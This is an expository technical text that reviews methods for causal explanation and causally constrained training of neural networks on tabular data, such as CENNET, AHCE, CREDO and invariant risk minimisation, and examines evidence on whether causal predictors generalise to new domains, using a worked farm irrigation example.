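*A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda, 2025) presents CENNET, which applies causal methods to the network's internal units and does not need a causal graph from the user. For each unit in the last hidden layer, CENNET runs a causal discovery algorithm on the unit's output and the network's inputs to find inputs that remain associated with the unit whatever other inputs are known. It then scores these inputs, alone and in combination, by how informative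 they are about the units and how strongly the units affect the output.

This could in principle separate a root cause from an intermediate. If a hidden unit computes only a function of soil moisture, the water provides no further information about the unit once the moisture is known, and CENNET should drop the water. However, the experiments first sort numerical variables into three categories, which loses detail. If a unit combines several intermediates, their categories may not determine its output, so a root cause can remain informative and look like a direct influence.

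Isozaki and colleagues trained perceptrons with hidden layers of 16 and 5 units on data from four published expert models, including one of car insurance and one of hailstorms. They compared how highly CENNET, SHAP, two versions of LIME and another method ranked the target's direct causes. CENNET did best in seven of ten settings. In one hailstorm task, it gave the direct causes an average rank of 1.4, compared with 7.7 for SHAP. In one of the three settings where it did not do best, it gave them an average rank of 28, compared with about 7 for LIME.

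The ranking measures agreement with the graph that produced the data. It doesn't test whether the network relies on the direct causes. If an effect of the target is easier to use, the network might rely on that instead, and a faithful explanation would then rank the effect first and score lower in this comparison.

An early version of CENNET raises the same issue. It searched for direct causes of the network's final output and left out a variable that has a small direct effect on the target in the equations. Isozaki and colleagues took this as a reason to analyse the hidden units instead. But the network may have learned to ignore that variable, in which case leaving it out was correct. Varying that input in the trained network, with the others fixed, would have helped to show whether the network used it.

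## Can training make a network's function follow the causal structure?

One can change how a network learns instead of choosing an explanation after it is trained. The aim is a network whose output responds to irrigation, or does not respond to income, for the same reasons as the crop.

### The network as a causal model of its own output

In one sense, every feedforward network is already a structural causal model, because an equation computes each unit from the units in the layer before it. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, substitute these equations into one another until only the inputs and the output remain. They then define the average causal effect of setting an input to some value as the average output at that value, with the other inputs varying as they do in the data, minus a baseline. The baseline is the mean of that average output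 over the input's whole range.

In this model no input causes another, although hidden factors may make the inputs correlate. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this reasonable for images, where someone can paint over one pixel without changing its neighbours. For the farm's best predictor, f(x, m) = m, water has zero effect at every value under this model. Water can't have an indirect effect either, because the model contains no arrow from water to soil moisture.

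### Adding arrows between the inputs

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* adds the missing arrows to the network. For each input that is caused by other inputs, its method, AHCE, adds a small function that computes the input from those causes. The farm network would have one such function, from water to soil moisture. AHCE needs at least part of the causal graph and assumes there are no hidden common causes.

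Each pass through the training data has two phases:

1. Keep the extra functions fixed, feed in the measured values of all inputs, and train the rest of the network on its prediction error as usual.
2. Feed in measured values only for the root causes, and compute the other inputs from them in causal order. Train everything on the prediction error plus a penalty, which is the squared difference between the computed and the measured inputs.

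If everything is linear, the two phases agree. Let the network compute moisture as ax and predict w₁x + w₂m. On the farm, with unlimited data, phase 1 leads to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Phase 2 requires a = 1 and w₁ + aw₂ = 1, which the same weights satisfy. The network therefore learns the usual best predictor, plus a separate equation for moisture.

When relationships are curved, the phases can conflict, because phase 2 replaces the moisture with an estimate of its average. Suppose Y = M² + noise. For a field with x = 2 and m = 2, phase 1 trains the output towards 4. But among all fields with x = 2, moisture varies around 2 with variance 1, so their average yield is 5, and phase 2 trains the output for the same inputs towards 5.

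After training, AHCE compares an input's new value with a baseline value. To measure the direct effect, it changes the input but keeps the variables that the input influences at their baseline values. To measure the indirect effect, it keeps the input at its baseline and gives those variables the values they would take after the change. The total effect includes both changes. If water rises from 0 to 1, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 1 for the function m, while both are ½ for ½x + ½m. The paper describes the total effect as the sum of the other two, but this fails when inputs interact. For f(x, m) = xm, the same rise has a total effect of 1, although the direct and indirect effects are both 0.

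Averaging the output over all combinations of the other inputs would be slow, so the AHCE researchers, like Chattopadhyay and colleagues, evaluate the network at the average inputs and add a correction for the curvature of the function and the spread of the inputs.

They tested the method on 1,000 rows of data generated from known equations, in which the root cause W affects the target only through Z and X. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated total effects.

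| Method | W | Z | X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, Chattopadhyay and colleagues' effects | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary network, causal Shapley values | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| AHCE | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Most of the improvement is in W, as one would expect, because W has only indirect effects and Chattopadhyay and colleagues' definition leaves those out. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ordinary training produced a worse function. One could also train an ordinary network, fit the equations between the inputs separately, and combine the two to get total effects. For the farm, this would give the same answer as AHCE, but the experiments don't include it as a baseline.

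The results for indirect effects are less convincing. AHCE's average error was 1.67, compared with 1.72 for causal Shapley values. Since W has no direct effect, its indirect and total effects should be equal, yet AHCE's error for W was 3.09 for the indirect effect and 0.04 for the total effect. Either the two sets of results use different scales, or the network learned a large direct effect that offsets an error in the indirect effect.

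On a data set of protein signals with a known graph, AHCE's average error in total effects was 0.22, compared with 0.71 for Chattopadhyay and colleagues' method. On simulated lung cancer data, the errors were 0.54 and 0.78, but AHCE's had a standard deviation of 0.33. AHCE had little effect on predictive accuracy. Prediction error rose from 0.008 to 0.010 on the synthetic data, and classification accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

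### Penalising unwanted effects

Prior knowledge can also enter through the loss. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, give the example of predicting body mass index. Owning a dog may lower it by making people walk more, but a network that already knows how far someone walks shouldn't also respond to the dog. Their method, CREDO, asks an expert for the expected shape of an effect, such as zero, rising or U-shaped, and minimises

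prediction error + λ × average of max(0, |∂f/∂x − g′(x)| − ε).

Here g is the expected effect, ε is a tolerance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the expected direct effect is zero, g′ is 0. To constrain a total effect, CREDO adds the change that reaches the output through the intermediate variables, so it also needs the equations for those variables.

The choice of which effect to penalize matters in the chain where soil moisture almost equals water. A penalty for departing from a total effect of 1 would not distinguish between m, ½x + ½m and x, because all three have that total effect. A strong penalty on water's direct effect would leave only m. With 100 rows, it would cut the standard error of moisture's weight in a linear model from about 1.0 to 0.1. The predictor would then keep working after the farmer installed drains.

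However, CREDO computes the penalty only at the training rows. The function m + 3 max(0, x − m − ½), which responds to water only in very unusual fields, would incur almost no penalty but would still make the wrong prediction for a drained field.

Kancheti and colleagues simulated data from a published model of grape growing, in which potassium and polyphenols affect the yield only indirectly. An ordinary network's output still depended on them directly, with errors of 0.22 and 0.27 in the estimated direct effects. Training with CREDO reduced both errors to 0.000 and lowered accuracy only from 82.95 to 82.60 per cent. This supports the suspicion that ordinary networks can depend on redundant causes that hardly improve their predictions.

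The penalty lowered accuracy more on the Boston house price data, from 88.2 to 85.3 per cent. On a fuel consumption data set, CREDO made predictions slightly worse when the researchers added a little noise to the test inputs, but raised accuracy from 68 to 80 per cent when they added a lot. Nobody knows the true effects in real data like these, so a close match to the expected shape shows that the penalty worked but doesn't show that the expert was right.

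Some methods require less expert knowledge. CASTLE (Kyono et al., 2020) adds causal graph discovery as an auxiliary task during training. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) suggests penalising weights more strongly than prediction alone would require when the goal is a causal model, but he stresses that his assumptions are oversimplified. In the nearly noiseless chain, a stronger penalty on squared weights would make the network follow the causal structure less closely, because it moves weight from moisture to water.

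### Looking for relationships that stay the same

If data come from several environments, such as regions or hospitals, comparing them can reveal which relationships are stable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides a network into a part that transforms the inputs and a final predictor. IRM minimises the total error over the training environments, on condition that the same final predictor is optimal in each environment (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, *When Shift Happens*, 2025).

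Suppose the noise in the yield has variance 1 in one region and 4 in another, and the noise in the income always has variance 1. The best predictor weights the evidence by precision, so it is ½m + ½z in the first region and 0.2m + 0.8z in the second. No single pair of weights is best in both, but the best weight for moisture alone is 1 in each region. Among linear combinations of moisture and income, only f = m and f = 0 meet IRM's condition.

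Ordinary training on equal numbers of fields from both regions gives about 0.29m + 0.71z. The table compares the expected squared errors.

| Variance of yield noise | Income | Moisture only | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | noise variance 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 4 | noise variance 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | noise variance 1.8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | noise variance 4 | 1 | 2.12 |
| 1 | unrelated to yield, same spread | 1 | 4.06 |

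Ignoring income makes predictions of the yield much less accurate in both training regions. It improves them only if income becomes a much worse predictor of the yield. With yield noise of 1, this happens when the income noise variance exceeds about 1.8.

IRM's condition does not distinguish the root cause, water, from the intermediate, moisture, here because water alone also has a best weight of 1 in both regions. IRM would select moisture only because it gives a lower error, and that advantage almost disappears when moisture nearly equals water. Distinguishing them would require training data from an environment where moisture depends on water differently, such as a region with drained fields.

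### Do causal predictors do better in new places?

The theoretical argument for using only causes is about worst-case error. If the inputs include all the target's direct causes, and a new environment changes the inputs but not the equation that determines the target, then a predictor that uses only those causes has the lowest possible maximum error over arbitrarily large changes, though real changes may be much milder.

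Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on the features that almost certainly cause the target, on a wider set of "arguably causal" features, and on all available features. For diabetes, for example, they counted education and former smoking as causes. They counted obesity as arguably causal because diabetes and its treatment can also affect weight. They counted high blood pressure as an effect.

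Models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in all 16 tasks, both in the original domain and in the new one. In seven tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains than the causal models' accuracy did. The causal models had a smaller drop in only one task, where they simply predicted the more common answer.

Five tasks included effects of the target. Adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain in all five, although in two of them models that used only the effects did extremely badly there. Nastl and Hardt also tried IRM and similar methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains, but none of these methods did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

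The causal sets were often very small, such as 4 of 23 features for income and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common answer. The comparison therefore measures how much information the models lost as well as how stable the remaining relationships were. The arguably causal sets reduce this problem but may include effects of the target. Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory but make its assumptions look unrealistic for such data.

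Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the supposedly causal features, such as birthplace and race in the income task, were among those whose relationship with the target changed most between domains, while many others were stable. They suspect misclassified features or hidden common causes.

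Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where the causal predictor does better. In the test data, they reversed the sign of the other features' relationship with the target, which almost guarantees that result. Their equation also computes the target from the features they call non-causal, so the simulation shows the danger of relying on features whose relationship with the target can change, whether or not those features are causes.

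Reddy and colleagues blame hidden common causes whose distribution differs between environments. For example, on the farm with unrecorded fertility, the best predictor is m + ½x, but if the variance of fertility rises from 1 to 4, the best weight on water rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The old predictor is then no longer the best, even though it uses only causes of the yield. A soil test would help because its result carries information about fertility, even though the result doesn't affect the crop.

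Their experiments on eight tasks include results for multilayer perceptrons, in per cent:

| Features | Perceptron, familiar domain | Perceptron, new domain | XGBoost, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 80.5 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| Arguably causal | 81.9 | 73.8 | 76.7 |
| All | 83.6 | 73.3 | 77.0 |

Using all the features instead of only the arguably causal ones raised the perceptron's score by 1.7 points in the familiar domain and lowered it by 0.5 in the new one. These are averages over five random training settings, so the half-point loss may be due to chance. Still, the benefit of using all the features is less clear for perceptrons than for XGBoost.

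With all the features, IRM reached only 64.9 per cent accuracy in new domains and 71.2 per cent in familiar ones. Ignoring unstable features could explain some of its accuracy loss in familiar domains, but it did worse than a perceptron given only the causal features, so it probably also fitted the data badly. A table in the 2026 conference slides, *When Shifts Happen*, gives a wider gap in new domains, with 80.9 per cent for the perceptron and 65.5 per cent for IRM.

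### Which importance scores come to agree?

Training a network to ignore effects of the target makes some explanations more similar. The table shows how much of the prediction each method attributes to income for a field where water, moisture and income are all one unit above average.

| Function | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | do-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½m + ½z | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
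| m | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

Once the function ignores income, three of the methods give income no credit, and only conditional removal still gives it some. But the methods still disagree about water, since for f = m marginal removal gives water 0 and causal removal gives it ½, regardless of how the network learned that function.

If a network has its own equation for moisture, the credit can also be divided between the two independent parts of the prediction m described earlier, water, x, and a remainder, n = m − x. All three removal rules give the same credit to each part. In a field with x = 2 and m = 1, water gets 2 and the remainder gets −1.

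The scores for x + n equal the asymmetric Shapley values for water and moisture in causal order. They also match the effect of irrigation, since one more unit of water raises both the yield and the prediction by one. Scores for accuracy differ from both, because water and the remainder each reduce the mean squared error by one.

The split still depends on the arrow the user supplied. If the arrow were reversed, the network would learn to compute water as ½m and make the same predictions, but moisture would get all the credit.
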